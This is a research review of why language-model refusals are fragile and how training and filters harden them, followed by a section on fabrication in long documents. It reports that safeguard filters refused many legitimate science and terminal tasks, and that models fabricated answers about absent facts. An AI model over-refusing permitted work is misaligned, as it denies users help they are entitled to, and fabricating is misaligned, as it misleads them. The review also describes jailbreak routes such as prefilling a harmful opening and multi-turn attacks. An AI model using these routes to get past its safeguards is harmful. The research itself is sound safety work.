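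The experiment is weaker evidence about resisting jailbreaks than about controlling toxic language. The researchers attacked the models with 200 harmful requests. Without steering, the attacks succeeded 80 percent of the time on the clean model and 82 percent on the model with 10 percent forum text. With strong steering, the rates fell to 46 and 38.5 percent. The gap between the two steered models is 15 requests, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in eight.

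In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) studied refusals more directly. They scored web text for harm on a scale from 0 to 5 and trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different versions of it. After the same kind of safety fine-tuning, the models almost never complied with direct harmful requests, but differences appeared when the researchers fine-tuned them again on harmless school mathematics.

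| Pretraining data | Attack success rate after mathematics fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| All web text, unaltered | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| Safest text and rewritten harmful text | 33.6% |
| The same, with added refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, with added moral education | 20.0% |

The rewritten text kept the subject of mildly or moderately harmful passages but explained why the material was sensitive or dangerous. For the most harmful passages, another language model wrote conversations in which an assistant refused a related request, then turned them into educational articles. The researchers also marked harmful passages with a special tag during pretraining and made the finished model avoid continuations likely to produce the tag, which reduced the rate to about 8 percent. Introducing the tag only during fine-tuning left the rate at about 30 percent.

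These figures measure whether refusals survive harmless retraining, not whether they withstand a cleverly worded request. The models compared also saw different amounts of synthetic text. Still, the figures suggest that a model trained only on safe text can have less durable refusals than one that has learned about harm in a suitable context.

*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by an overlapping team, varied when the rewritten text and refusals entered training. It used the same model size and 600 billion training tokens. Among the base models, the one trained only on safe text was the least safe under ordinary sampling. The safest models began with safe text and received the rewritten text and refusals after 20 or 60 percent of training. Starting at 20 percent also gave the most durable refusals after mathematics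 fine-tuning. Under ordinary sampling, however, the timing did not noticeably affect how well the models resisted optimised jailbreaks.

Starting early also made harmful and harmless text easier to tell apart using the model's internal activity, and it gave the best results when the model used the tag to avoid harmful continuations. Models that started later also saw less special material in total, so the experiment varied both amount and timing. But the amount cannot fully explain the results, because more material did not consistently make the models safer.

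O'Brien and colleagues suggest that these findings differ from their own because knowledge and tendencies depend on data in different ways. Detailed technical knowledge comes from a small set of documents, and a model trained without them cannot easily make up for the missing knowledge. Insulting people or trying to comply with a harmful request takes little specialised knowledge, so removing examples does not reliably prevent it. Exposure to examples can teach the model to recognise such behaviour, and later training can build on that recognition.

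This distinction fits most of the evidence, but it remains a hypothesis. The experiments used different model sizes, filters and tests, and none varied both kinds of data in the same model. Rathi and Radford's refusal result suggests that a model may need only enough exposure to a subject to recognise it, much less than it needs to answer questions about it.

### Harmful answers from harmless data

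Even removing all harmful text from the training data may not be enough to prevent jailbreaks. In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) created an artificial world in which drugs, alone or in pairs, have good or bad effects. They classed a statement about what a drug does as harmless even when the effect was bad, because patients need to know about side effects. A statement counted as harmful only if it started from a bad effect and named a drug that could cause it. The researchers pretrained small models (135 million parameters) on different selections of these statements, then taught them to refuse harmful questions.

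All the models refused direct requests. But after fine-tuning on harmless data, a model pretrained without harmful statements gave harmful answers 43.2 percent of the time. An attack that left the model's parameters unchanged succeeded 30.6 percent of the time. The model was trained on descriptions of side effects and on harmless examples of reasoning from an effect back to a drug, so it could combine the two. Rewriting the harmful statements as warnings led to higher rates, 62.0 and 43.0 percent respectively.

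Removing every mention of a bad effect brought both rates close to zero, but accuracy on harmless questions fell from 73.5 to 53.9 percent. In this world, the facts needed for a harmful answer are the same facts an ordinary patient needs. Filtering is easier when hazardous knowledge appears mainly in specialist documents, as in the biology experiment, and reduces accuracy on harmless questions more when that knowledge follows from widely useful facts.

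Li, Tang and colleagues instead inserted a label after each short passage of training text, saying whether the passage was safe and, if not, what kind of harm it contained. They ended the text after any unsafe label so that the model would learn to stop there. Combined with filtering, this reduced the success rates to 2.2 percent after fine-tuning and 7.6 percent under the other attack. Accuracy on harmless questions was 75.0 percent.

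A model with 1.7 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens of real web text with these labels, resisted attacks better than both a standard model and the model from *Safety Pretraining*. The labels also appeared in its fine-tuning data, so the improvement over the standard model did not come from pretraining alone. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) likewise favours adding examples of good behaviour and reports that synthetic text of this kind complements post-training with little effect on general abilities.

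Image generators show a similar pattern. In *No Safe Dose* (2026), models trained without any unsafe images still produced some, apparently by combining elements of safe ones. A component designed for safety lowered the rate of unsafe output only to 9.6 percent. Later fine-tuning on only safe images raised the rate, whatever the original training mix. Image and language models differ too much to apply these rates to language models, but the results make it less likely that the artificial drug world is a special case.

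Developers can combine these approaches by removing detailed instructions, keeping enough description for the model to recognise harm, and adding examples of how to respond. This is difficult because the useful description and the dangerous detail may be in the same document. Rewriting the document can separate them, but this requires generating large amounts of synthetic text. Token filtering can also help, because it can remove smaller pieces than document filtering can.

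Rathi and Radford report that most leading laboratories already do some basic filtering of their training data. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a recent case, in which Beam's developers removed sexual content and sensitive personal data from the pretraining corpus. They then trained a separate copy of the model for safety and transferred its behaviour to the final model. They put off filters tailored to individual harms until future models.

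## Which flaws in optimisation make refusals fragile?

Gaps in safety data help explain why refusals fail on unfamiliar requests. The way developers optimise refusals also makes them fragile, because standard training methods mainly change how a model begins its answer. If the model gets past its first few words without refusing, safety training has much less influence on the rest of the answer.

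### Safety training mostly changes the first few tokens

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) calls this problem "shallow safety alignment". Qi, Panda and colleagues compared base and post-trained versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B on 330 harmful requests. The post-trained models nearly always opened their refusals with the same few words. Llama began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1 percent of the time, and Gemma with "I am unable" 96.7 percent of the time.

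Starting an answer with a refusal is almost enough to make a base model safe. The base versions of Llama and Gemma gave harmful answers to 68.6 and 85.4 percent of the requests, respectively. Starting each answer with "I apologize, but I cannot" and letting the base model continue reduced those rates to 2.1 and 1.0 percent. In ordinary text, a refusal rarely turns into compliance, so a base model has already learned to continue a refusal once it has begun. Safety training can therefore take a shortcut by making a few opening words more likely without changing much else.

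To find out whether real safety training takes this shortcut, Qi and colleagues measured how far the base and post-trained models differed at each position in an answer. They first collected a harmful answer to each of the 330 requests from a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5 Turbo. For each position k, they gave both models the request and the first k − 1 tokens of the harmful answer, then compared the models' predictions for the next token:

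D_k = Σ_v p_trained(v) × ln [p_trained(v) / p_base(v)]

The sum covers every token v in the vocabulary. This is the D_KL of the RLHF objective, applied to one token at a time. For example, suppose the first token of a refusal has a probability of 5 percent in the base model and 98 percent in the trained one. If all other tokens count as one alternative, D₁ is 2.84. If, 20 tokens into the harmful answer, the base model has a 10 percent chance of breaking off and the trained model has a 15 percent chance, the divergence there is only 0.01.

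In both model families, the measured difference was much larger at the first few tokens than at later ones, and the models' behaviour matched this pattern. Llama 2 7B Chat almost never complied with the requests when asked directly. When given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it produced harmful content 42.1 percent of the time, and with 40 tokens the rate was 57.0 percent.

### Why the loss favours shallow refusals

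The probability of a harmful answer h to a request x is a product of two factors:

P(h | x) = P(first token | x) × P(rest of h | x, first token)

Training can bring the product close to zero by reducing the first factor alone, and the usual training data do little to reduce the second. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates example answers, and people do not normally write examples that begin a harmful answer and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, the reward model scores answers that the model generates. Once the model refuses from the first token in 999 of 1,000 attempts, only one attempt has a harmful opening, so the reward model can almost never penalise what the model writes after one.

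The cross-entropy loss adds to the problem. The model computes each token's probability from a raw score, and the slope of the loss with respect to the correct token's score has size 1 − p, where p is that token's probability. If a base model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 0.05, the slope is 0.95. A few words into the refusal, the model may already give the next word a probability of 0.99. The slope there is 0.01, so training on that word changes the model very little.

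*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) derives a formal version of this argument. "Autoregressive consistency" is a model's tendency to continue an answer in the way it began. Where this tendency is strong, the predictions at late positions have small gradients, meaning they change little when the parameters change. This holds for any training objective, so a training step from the base model mainly changes the early tokens.

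*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) gives a broader explanation of shallow refusals, but it is unlikely to be sufficient on its own. The explanation is that early tokens affect every later prediction, so the parameters behind them receive contributions from many terms of the loss, whether developers use supervised fine-tuning, RLHF or DPO. But pretraining has the same structure, and models still learn to predict late tokens well. The more specific explanation, that safety data contain only refusals that start at the first token and are easy to continue, fits better.

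### Training a model to refuse partway through an answer

If missing examples are part of the cause, adding them should help. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on 256 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer and a refusal. Half the time, the training text started with the refusal. Otherwise, it contained between 1 and 100 tokens of the harmful answer before switching to the refusal, and the loss covered only the refusal. A refusal is very unlikely at the switch, so the loss and its gradient are large at positions where ordinary safety training has little effect. To preserve the model's usual behaviour, Qi and colleagues also trained it on harmless instructions paired with its own earlier answers.

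After this training, the model gave harmful content in 2.8 percent of cases when given five tokens of a harmful answer (down from 42.1 percent), and in 4.5 percent when given 40 (down from 57.0 percent). Its predictions also differed more from the base model's at later positions. Its general ability fell slightly, with its win rate dropping from 51.8 to 49.5 percent on a test that compares its answers with those of an older OpenAI model.

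These tests closely resembled the new training examples, so a large gain was to be expected. Deeper refusals also helped against two kinds of attack that the training did not imitate. On the same 330 requests, the success rate fell from 54.9 to 11.3 percent for attacks that alter the sampling settings, and from 36.5 to 18.4 percent for attacks that use optimised text. Attacks with optimised text still succeeded about half as often as before, so shallow training is probably not the only reason they work. Later fine-tuning can also weaken refusals, even when its data are harmless, but penalising changes to the first few tokens greatly reduces the damage.

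The order of training examples may also affect how fragile refusals are. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares standard DPO with a staged curriculum, which presents examples in a planned order. The researchers measured how strongly each method suppressed the tokens of 200 unsafe answers. Between token positions 20 and 100, average suppression across three models was 3.3 with standard DPO and 9.0 with the curriculum. The curriculum also made the models more resistant when an answer had already begun harmfully.

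### Why direct preference optimisation suits refusal badly

DPO trains a model on pairs of answers, and for safety each pair consists of a refusal and a harmful answer. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, traced its weakness to the gradient of its loss. Let r_s be the refusal's probability under the new model divided by its probability under the starting model, and let r_h be the same ratio for the harmful answer. The loss is

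L_DPO = −ln σ(β × [ln r_s − ln r_h]), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

Only the gap between the two ratios matters, so the model can lower the loss by making the refusal more likely or by making the harmful answer less likely. The gradient pushes in both directions, and one weight multiplies both pushes:

w = r_h^β / (r_s^β + r_h^β)

At the start of training, both ratios are 1 and w is 0.5. Suppose β is 0.5, the value Zhao and colleagues used, and the harmful answer becomes about 22,000 times less likely while the refusal's probability does not change. The weight falls to 0.0067, and learning from this pair almost stops, although the model is no more likely to give the refusal than before. The probability of a long harmful answer can easily fall this far, because a reduction of about 10 percent in the probability of each of 100 tokens is enough.

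A second flaw is that the loss function does not ensure that probability taken from a harmful answer goes to the refusal. It could go to a differently worded harmful answer that appears nowhere in the training data. Measurements support this concern. After a harmful opening, the model trained with DPO gave the tokens of a refusal a lower probability than the original model did.

Zhao and colleagues replaced the single comparison with two separate terms, a method they call DOOR:

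L_DOOR = −ln P(refusal | request and start of harmful answer) − (2/β) × ln σ(−β × ln r_h)

The first term is the cross-entropy loss on a refusal that begins partway through a harmful answer, as in Qi and colleagues' training. Its slope does not depend on r_h, so the model keeps learning to refuse however unlikely the harmful answer becomes. The second term lowers the probability of the harmful answer. Another version, W-DOOR, gives more weight to the tokens that matter most for refusing, such as "cannot". It divides each token's probability under a safer model by its probability under the starting model and weights the token by the fifth root of the result, so a token that is 32 times as likely under the safer model counts double.

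The table shows results for Llama 3 8B. All four training methods used examples with harmful openings. The first three columns of figures are attack success rates, and the last is the refusal rate on XSTest, a benchmark for over-refusal (refusing harmless requests).

| Training | Harmful opening | Optimised text | Several turns | XSTest refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 54.7% | 30.7% | 52.1% | 40.9% |
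| DPO | 21.0% | 13.3% | 52.1% | 45.6% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 7.1% | 14.3% | 51.1% | 39.6% |
| DOOR | 5.5% | 9.3% | 48.9% | 40.7% |
| W-DOOR | 3.4% | 9.3% | 44.7% | 44.0% |

The first column supports the gradient analysis, since DPO reduced the success rate much less than the methods that train on refusals directly. But plain supervised fine-tuning accounts for 13.9 of the 17.6 percentage points of improvement over DPO, and the new loss adds only the other 3.7. The methods ranked in the same order on Gemma 2 2B, where the rate fell from 34.6 percent to 6.0 with DPO, 1.0 with supervised fine-tuning and 0.5 with W-DOOR. Both models are small, and neither study tested the method as part of a large developer's full post-training.

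None of the methods helped Llama much in multi-turn conversations. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the refusal training lacked such conversations. If so, the problem comes as much from missing data as from the loss function.

W-DOOR also increased over-refusal by about three percentage points on Llama, possibly because the researchers cut the harmful answers at random points. Some of the openings contained nothing harmful, and the model may have learned to refuse after those too. However, over-refusal does not always rise with safety. As training continued, the attack success rate and the over-refusal rate often both fell, perhaps because the model got better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones.

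### What safety training changes inside the model

Output probabilities show where in an answer training has changed a model's behaviour, but they do not show what has changed inside the network. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, searched for the parameters that a model needs in order to produce harmful answers. They gave each parameter W a score:

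score = W × ∂L/∂W

Here L is the loss on a set of harmful answers, and ∂L/∂W is its slope with respect to W. Setting W to zero changes L by roughly the negative of this score, so removing a parameter with a strongly negative score would raise L and make the harmful answers less likely. The researchers spared any parameter that was also important for harmless tasks and set the top-ranked of the rest to zero.

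Removing 0.0005 to 0.001 percent of the parameters, or about 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion, sharply reduced harmful answers under several kinds of jailbreak. The models mostly kept their general abilities. Instruction following declined most, partly because the models refused more harmless requests. But refusal does not explain the whole reduction, because models that could no longer refuse often produced incoherent text instead of usable harmful answers. The parameters also overlapped across types of harm. Removing those identified from malware requests also reduced hate speech and instructions for physical harm.

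Some of these results support the account of shallow training. The altered models could still recognise harmful requests and explain what was wrong with them, and retraining largely restored their ability to produce harmful answers, so the underlying knowledge remained. Orgad and colleagues conclude that safety training leaves these abilities in place and builds a "gate" of refusal in front of them. Earlier research they cite traced this gate to a single direction, or pattern, in a model's internal activity.

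*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) adds evidence that a model can still recognise harm while continuing a harmful answer. The researchers inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn into the middle of harmful answers. The model's internal activity at that marker distinguished harmful answers from harmless ones more clearly as the answers grew longer. Activity at the last token of the answer itself gave a much weaker signal. Similarly, models can recognise harmful requests in languages in which they seldom refuse.

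Other results suggest that the shallow account is incomplete. Orgad and colleagues found it much easier to separate harmful answers from general abilities in post-trained models than in base models. They also removed parameters from versions of Olmo 3 7B saved at successive stages of training. In the version saved after supervised fine-tuning, this reduced harmful answers mainly by triggering refusals. From the DPO stage onwards, removing parameters also impaired harmful answers in models that could no longer refuse. Safety training had apparently reorganised the parameters behind harmful answers, as well as adding a refusal at the start. This fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that DPO mostly suppresses harmful answers, though neither study tested the connection.

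The separation does not seem to be a by-product of the method, because factual knowledge could not be removed as cleanly in a control test. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) used similar pruning on sycophancy and found that it also made models less willing to accept corrections from reliable sources. The cause of the reorganisation is less certain, because post-trained models have had more training of every kind. Orgad and colleagues acknowledge that only a controlled experiment could isolate the effect of safety training.

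On balance, the 2026 findings support the shallow account of how models behave, but suggest it is incomplete as an account of what training does to them. Both can be true because parameters can change roles without much change in the probabilities that Qi and colleagues measured. Training taught the models more than an opening phrase, but it did not remove their ability to continue a harmful answer once it had begun.

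### What better training has achieved in current models

Qi and colleagues tested models from 2023 and 2024, and developers have since made refusals much more robust. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes jailbreak tests on the model without the filters that protect the finished product, so any improvement on these tests must come from the model itself. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

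This comparison probably overstates the progress, because OpenAI's fixed test set consists of attacks designed to defeat earlier models. But half of these attacks came from an attacker model that OpenAI had not used to produce training data, which makes the improvement more convincing. So does a separate test, in which attackers different from those in training adapted to Astra's answers over several turns. Astra did better than earlier models there too, even when a single unsafe answer in a series of attempts counted as a failure. That standard is demanding because small risks add up over repeated attempts.

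OpenAI credits the improvement to new robustness training. The improvement does not show that Astra's refusals are deeper in Qi and colleagues' sense, because training on a wider variety of attacks could produce the same scores. OpenAI also reports that Astra handled harmful requests more safely than its predecessors and refused fewer harmless ones.

Anthropic also reports that its models themselves rarely over-refuse. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, it found very low over-refusal rates on requests about its usage policy, user wellbeing and bias. In July, Anthropic described Claude Opus 5's rate as among the lowest of any recent model, and the model still responded harmlessly to most of the harmful requests.

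### What added filters achieve, and what they cost

Anthropic sells one model under two names. As its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains, Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is available to everyone, while approved organisations can apply for Mythos. Any difference in their scores on the same test comes from these filters, not from what the model learned.

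The filters offer strong protection. Anthropic said that breaking the cybersecurity safeguards in the June versions was extremely difficult but not impossible. It reported no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1, which was released in September.

The filters also block much legitimate work. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 refused about 35 percent of tasks on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, and that the safeguards flagged science questions as cybersecurity or biology. Another tester, Vals AI, reported that Fable 5 refused nearly all questions in those two fields. These tests contain many more technical questions than ordinary conversations do, so they do not measure how often a typical user is refused. But the model itself very rarely refuses legitimate requests, which suggests that the filters caused most of the unnecessary refusals.

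In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the blogger paddo (2026) pointed to a direct measurement in Anthropic's own results for the next version. Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 percentage points below Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, because tasks unrelated to cybersecurity triggered the cybersecurity filters. Anthropic says that Fable 5.1's filters block fewer harmless requests than Fable 5's did at launch, but are still more likely to intervene than Opus 5's. The company chose a wider safety margin because the model's cybersecurity abilities had increased.

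Filters block some harmless requests partly because users are told when a filter has intervened. In a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic explained that visible safeguards are easier to work around than hidden ones, so they must block more requests, including harmless ones, to be equally robust. Anthropic nevertheless decided that hiding the safeguards had been a mistake.

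Even when a product uses filters, its safety can still depend on how well its models have learned to refuse. When Fable's filters intervene, the product can pass the request to an older model instead of ending the conversation. According to paddo, every successful attack in Anthropic's own tests of version 5.1 ran on this fallback model.

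## Do long texts make models fabricate more?

Long texts make it harder for many models to find facts. Some models also fabricate more as the text grows, but this effect is less consistent. One 2026 study of 35 models found that fabrication usually rose with length, while a separate study of five models found none at any length. Most of the proposed mechanisms explain why a model misses a fact in the text, not why it invents one.

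### Few long examples and unfamiliar distances

Training texts contain many pairs of tokens that are close together and few that are far apart. A 500-token document has no two tokens 1,000 apart. Even a text that fills a 2,048-token window has 2,047 pairs of neighbouring tokens but only one pair at the maximum distance. If |s| is the length of a training text s, the number of pairs at distance i in the whole corpus is

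f(i) = Σ_s max(|s| − i, 0)

An, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does the Effective Context Length of LLMs Fall Short?*, calculated how often each distance between tokens occurs in SlimPajama, a widely used pretraining corpus. With a 2,048-token window, distances of up to 1,024 tokens made up more than 80 percent of the total, and distances of 1,536 or more made up less than 5 percent. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) adds that rare positions contribute almost nothing to the training loss, so a model learns little about how to handle them.

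An and colleagues tested whether models handle long texts better when long distances between tokens occur more often in training. They pretrained two 1.3-billion-parameter models on the same corpus, one with a 2,048-token window and one with a 4,096-token window. They then hid four six-digit numbers in texts of increasing length and recorded the longest text in which each model could still find at least two. The model with the longer window reached 1,400 tokens after training on 400 billion tokens, while the other needed about a trillion. But when each model first managed 1,280 tokens, that distance had occurred about 100 billion times in its training. The frequency of a distance in training therefore predicted performance better than window size did. The evidence comes from only two models, and the researchers could not vary the frequency of one distance while holding everything else fixed.

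A second experiment isolates how models represent the distance between tokens. Attention doesn't account for word order by itself, so most current models use rotary position embedding. Before comparing two tokens, the network rotates the numbers that represent them by angles that depend on their positions, so the attention score depends on the distance between them. A distance that is rare in training produces a combination of angles that the network has seldom processed.

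An and colleagues replaced rare distances with common ones in models without retraining them. In a 128,000-token window, for example, subtracting 43,000 from every distance above that figure would keep all distances below about 85,000. A small correction preserved the order of neighbouring words. Across seven open models, the average score on the number-finding test rose by 18 points, and Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2 72B gained more than 10 points on harder long-text benchmarks. Because the parameters had not changed, the models must already have been able to use distant information once it was assigned a more common distance. The experiment provides good causal evidence about finding facts, but it did not measure fabrication.

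Unfamiliar distances may also explain a result that seemed to show length itself is harmful. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports a test in which researchers added filler to a prompt and masked it, so that attention ignored the filler but it still took up positions. With 30,000 masked tokens, the performance of Llama 3 and Mistral models still fell by at least 7.9 percent. On a programming test, Llama 3's score fell by 50 percent with masked filler and by 19.4 percent with blank space as filler.

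*Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) disputes this reading. Masking leaves a gap of thousands of positions between visible tokens, and no training text has such a gap. In a retrieval test at 32,000 tokens, masked filler reduced accuracy by 46 points, while the same filler left visible did not reduce it. The results were less clear-cut on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. A small Qwen model scored 59.1 percent without filler, 57.5 percent with 4,096 tokens of visible neutral text, and 53.9 percent when that text was masked. Visible blank space of the same length reduced the score to 36.0 percent, so some kinds of padding do harm even without masking. The paper includes no MMLU test with visible filler beyond about 4,000 tokens, so it is unclear how much length alone affects exam scores in longer texts.

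### Diluted attention and competing facts

Attention weights add up to one, so every additional token could take some weight from the relevant one. Suppose the relevant token's score is 10 points higher than the score of every other token. Its weight among n tokens is then

e¹⁰ / (e¹⁰ + n − 1)

If the relevant token's attention score is 10 higher than every other token's, softmax gives it 96 percent of the attention weight in a text of 1,000 tokens but only 15 percent in a text of 128,000. To keep the same weight, its lead would have to grow with the logarithm of the text's length. The lead may be smaller to begin with when the question and the relevant passage use different words.

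Dilution of this kind is possible but not inevitable. Visible filler adds tokens that compete for attention, yet it did not reduce retrieval accuracy in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*. Masked filler receives no attention, so dilution cannot explain the harm that masking did. Each layer of a model has many attention operations, and training can give some of them a large enough lead to avoid dilution in a long text. There is no clear experimental evidence that dilution causes fabrication.

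Similar facts are a more serious problem because their scores are close to the correct fact's score. In the same calculation, nine near-matches that each score one point less than the right token reduce its weight to 23 percent, even if the text contains nothing else. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* attributes retrieval losses to competition between items, which fits its finding that neutral filler was harmless.

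Longer realistic documents usually also contain more similar records that compete with the one being sought. In *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems*, Roig (2025) introduced RIKER, a benchmark made of invented leases, sales reports and staff evaluations. The 32,000-token version contained 110 documents, the 128,000-token version 369, and the 200,000-token version 637. A model looking for one tenant's rent in the longest version had 60 leases to choose from instead of 10. A fall in accuracy on this benchmark could come from more similar records, greater distances in the text, or both. The study did not add unrelated text while keeping the number of leases fixed, which would be necessary to separate the two causes.

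### Where a fact stands in the text

In 2023, *Lost in the Middle* reported that models used information at the beginning and end of a long text better than information in the middle. This pattern no longer holds for all models. In 2024, An and colleagues found that most failures in 13 open models involved facts in the first third of the text, farthest from the question at the end. This result fits their explanation that models struggle with distances that were rare in training better than it fits a special weakness in the middle.

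Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026), in *Not All Needles Are Found*, tested four more recent models on condensed versions of Balzac's *La Comédie humaine*. They inserted a paragraph of invented facts at ten depths in texts of ten lengths, then asked 30 questions about each text. Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2 found almost all the facts at every depth, even though Gemini's longest text had a million tokens. GPT-5 mini's accuracy fell to about 80 percent for facts exactly halfway through. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed the older U-shaped pattern. Its accuracy on questions that required an inference dropped to nearly 50 percent for facts in the middle, then recovered for later ones.

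In the same study, GPT-5 mini found all ten facts when they were mostly near the ends of the text, but none in one arrangement that scattered them mostly around the centre. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili call this a structural weakness. But each arrangement was tested with a single quiz of ten questions of each type, all about the same text, so one unlucky placement could have affected every answer.

### Finding facts and noticing that they are missing

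To avoid fabrication, a model has to recognise when a text does not contain an answer, which is a different task from finding a fact. Attention can give weight to the sentence that states a tenant's rent, but if the lease does not mention a pet deposit, there is no sentence for it to find. *Absence Bench* gave models an original document and an edited copy and asked which parts were missing. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 69.6 percent on a measure that penalises both missed omissions and false alarms, although the texts averaged only 5,000 tokens. The researchers attribute the difficulty to attention. Because the difficulty appears even in short texts, length can make it worse but is not its only cause.

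Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, separately measured how well 35 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, found facts and how often they fabricated them. Some questions asked for facts that a document stated. Others, called probes, asked about people or things that did not appear in any document, or about details that a particular document left out. At 32,000 tokens, GLM 4.5 Air and Llama 3.1 70B were almost equally good at finding facts, with best scores of 91.5 and 90.2 percent, but GLM fabricated answers to 3.4 percent of the probes and Llama to 49.5 percent. A benchmark without probes would rate the two models almost equally.

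Models that find more facts usually fabricate less. The published results for all 35 models at 32,000 tokens imply a correlation of about −0.7 between accuracy in finding facts and the rate of fabrication, which is stronger than the weak correlation Roig describes. There are large exceptions, however, and a model that is good at finding facts may still fail to notice when they are missing.

Model size did not explain the exceptions. The lowest fabrication rates for Llama 3.1 were 40 percent with 8 billion parameters, 50 percent with 70 billion and 27 percent with 405 billion. Roig concludes that resistance to fabrication comes mainly from training and varies by model family, although even within the GLM family rates ranged from 1.2 percent for GLM 4.5 to 16.3 percent for GLM 4.7. This would fit the argument that models learn to abstain only if training rewards it, but Roig compared finished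 models and did not know how their developers had rewarded them in training.

### How much fabrication rose with length

Roig ran each model eight times at each of four temperature settings and reported each model's lowest fabrication rate across the settings, so these figures are best cases. The lowest rate among the models was 1.19 percent at 32,000 tokens and 3.19 percent at 128,000, both for GLM 4.5. At 200,000 tokens, it was 10.25 percent, for Qwen3 Next 80B.

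The last figure is weaker evidence about length than it appears, because only 11 of the 35 models accepted 200,000 tokens. Of the seven models with rates below 10 percent at 32,000 tokens, five, including GLM 4.5, were not tested at 200,000. Comparing each model with itself is more informative. Between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, the best-case rate rose in 19 of 26 models and fell in seven, with a median rise of about 4 percentage points. All 11 models tested at 200,000 tokens fabricated more at that length than at 32,000, but the increase ranged from less than 1 point for Qwen3 4B to 62 points for GLM 4.6.

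Each length also had its own documents and questions. If the probes in the 128,000-token set were harder, most models' rates would rise together even if length had no effect. Roig's earlier study shows how much the choice of questions can matter. Its 32,000-token test had only about 11 different probes, and Qwen3 Next fabricated answers to 40.9 percent of them, compared with 9.6 percent at 128,000 tokens. In the later study, which used more questions, the model's rate at 32,000 tokens was 7 percent. The typical 4-point rise could therefore partly reflect the questions, but GLM 4.6's jump from 7 to 70 percent is much too large to plausibly explain this way.

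Roig works for Kamiwaza AI, an AI vendor, and so may have a commercial interest in how businesses choose and test models. The scoring was automatic and used answers fixed before the documents existed, which left little room for favouritism in individual judgments, but Roig still chose the questions. Nobody has yet repeated the comparison with a different benchmark design.

### A study that found no fabrication

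*Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, July 2026) reported the opposite result. Eliav invented a universe of 8,780 star systems, guilds and creatures, and gave five models descriptions of between 34 and 8,779 of them. The longest version had up to 512,000 tokens. In 5,760 answers to questions about details that the text never stated, no model fabricated anything. However, those answers came from only 120 different questions, each asked several times in four text formats. Only 960 of the answers were about texts in the two longest categories, and only two models took those tests.

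| | Roig | Eliav |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 35 open-weight models, 11 of them at 200,000 tokens | Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and two Qwen models; only Sonnet and Gemini beyond the 128,000-token level |
| Probes | People or things that appear nowhere, and optional details that one document omits | Details never stated about something that does appear |
| Instructions | Fixed answer formats, such as a number alone | The paper does not give the wording |
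| Scoring | Correct only if the answer is "Unknown", "N/A" or an equivalent | Correct if the model declines to answer |
| Fabrication | 1.19 percent at best, and above 10 percent for every model at 200,000 tokens | None |

Newer models could be part of the explanation. Roig tested models available in late 2025, and Eliav's group included more recent commercial ones. But Eliav's two Qwen models, with 27 and 35 billion parameters, also did not fabricate, while Roig's best-case fabrication rates for Qwen3 models of similar size ranged from 21 to 40 percent at 32,000 tokens.

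Claude Haiku 4.5 is a better comparison because both studies tested it. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili found that it fabricated answers to about 18 percent of their questions about missing information, even when they told it not to make anything up. Eliav found a rate of zero. Because the model was the same, the gap must come from differences in the text, questions, instructions or scoring.

The most likely reason the results differ is that the studies asked different kinds of questions. Roig drew the names of nonexistent people from the same pool as the real ones, and asked about a pet deposit missing from one lease when other leases could include one. A model could easily take an answer from a similar record. In Eliav's universe, all entries of one kind had the same fixed list of attributes, so a detail missing from one star system was probably missing from all of them, and the model had no similar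 value to take. If so, only Roig's questions tested whether a model could resist interference from similar records. The questions in the Balzac test were about a story, and a model can often guess a plausible answer to such questions.

Instructions also affect how often models fabricate. Roig's earlier study used format instructions such as "Reply with only the number", which may push a model to give a number even when none exists. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili measured the effect of instructions directly. With their ordinary prompt, which asked for the most logical answer, GPT-5 mini fabricated on 26 percent of the questions about missing information. Adding an instruction to reply that the text did not mention the answer, and not to make one up, reduced the rate to 10 percent. But in the longest texts, the same instruction reduced the share of stated facts that GPT-5 mini found from 89 to 72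 percent, because the model began to deny facts that were present. The instruction barely changed Gemini's or Claude's results.

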